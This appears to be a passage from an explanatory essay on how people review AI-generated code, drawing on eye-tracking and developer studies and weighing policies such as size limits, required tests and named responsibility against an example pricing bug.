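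These results suggest that where reviewers look can be a useful sign of how they review, but is a poor thing to optimise for. Experts look at certain lines because they have a question in mind, such as where the program stores its authors, and the recording doesn't capture that question. A novice who looks at line 8 because of a coloured bar still has to think of comparing it with the rule on line 2. Many of the people who missed the bug in Smith's study had looked at the faulty line, too. For the same reason, a company that rewarded reviewers for time spent on each line would probably make them look longer without necessarily improving their reviews.

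One participant complained that the plug-in didn't explain why the marked code was important. Marks that also said what to check, such as "check this limit against the pricing rule", might work better, but this experiment didn't test them. The experts had been reading to understand the program, not to find faults, so their gaze may also have been the wrong guide for checking.

### What "review AI code carefully" leaves out

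Khojah and colleagues write that company policies on AI-generated code often stress review and verification without specifying how to do them. A developer told to review carefully still has to decide how much to read, what to compare the code with, which tests to run, and what to do if they're still unsure. The instruction also doesn't establish who is responsible if the developer and the reviewer each assume the other has checked the pricing rule.

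Reviewers may also focus on the wrong things. Khojah and colleagues cite a finding by Beller and colleagues that only about 15% of the changes resulting from code review affected what the program did. Most concerned things like structure and documentation. A reviewer could follow the policy in good faith and suggest better variable names, but still miss the delivery limit.

A more specific rule for the shop might be: "For every price limit, test an order exactly at the limit, and take the expected price from the written policy." Anyone who followed it would catch the error on line 8. But a rule like this covers only the kinds of error its writers thought of.

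Three common proposals are to limit the size of a change, require tests, and name a person responsible for the code. None of the experiments described so far compared how many faults got through with and without one of these rules. The related evidence is mixed.

- **Size limits.** Khojah and colleagues used only short files and didn't compare them with long ones. A limit also doesn't reduce the total amount of reading. If an agent's 800-line change becomes four changes of 200 lines, a fault that depends on two distant parts may be harder to see.
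- **Required tests.** These help only if they include the right cases with the right answers. One of Perry's participants wrote tests for insecure code and saw them pass.
- **Named responsibility.** Daryanto's students used less AI code when they worked with a partner, whether or not they felt more responsible for understanding it.

Telling people what to look for may not be enough either. Mousavi and colleagues told their freelancers that the code would be evaluated for security, yet none of the programs they examined was fully secure. The notice may still have helped a little, since every freelancer received it and there was no group without it for comparison.

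Instructions about how to read or write code have also had limited results. *GazePrinter* cites an experiment by Villalobos and colleagues in which 33 students reviewed C code from different perspectives, which made no difference to their performance. The experiment by Park and colleagues on logical correctness also tested the rule that code should minimise nesting (conditions or loops inside others). People had shorter fixations when they reviewed code that followed the rule, so it probably made the code easier to read. A team could reasonably adopt it for that reason, but it wouldn't help with the shop function, which has no nested conditions and is already easy to read.
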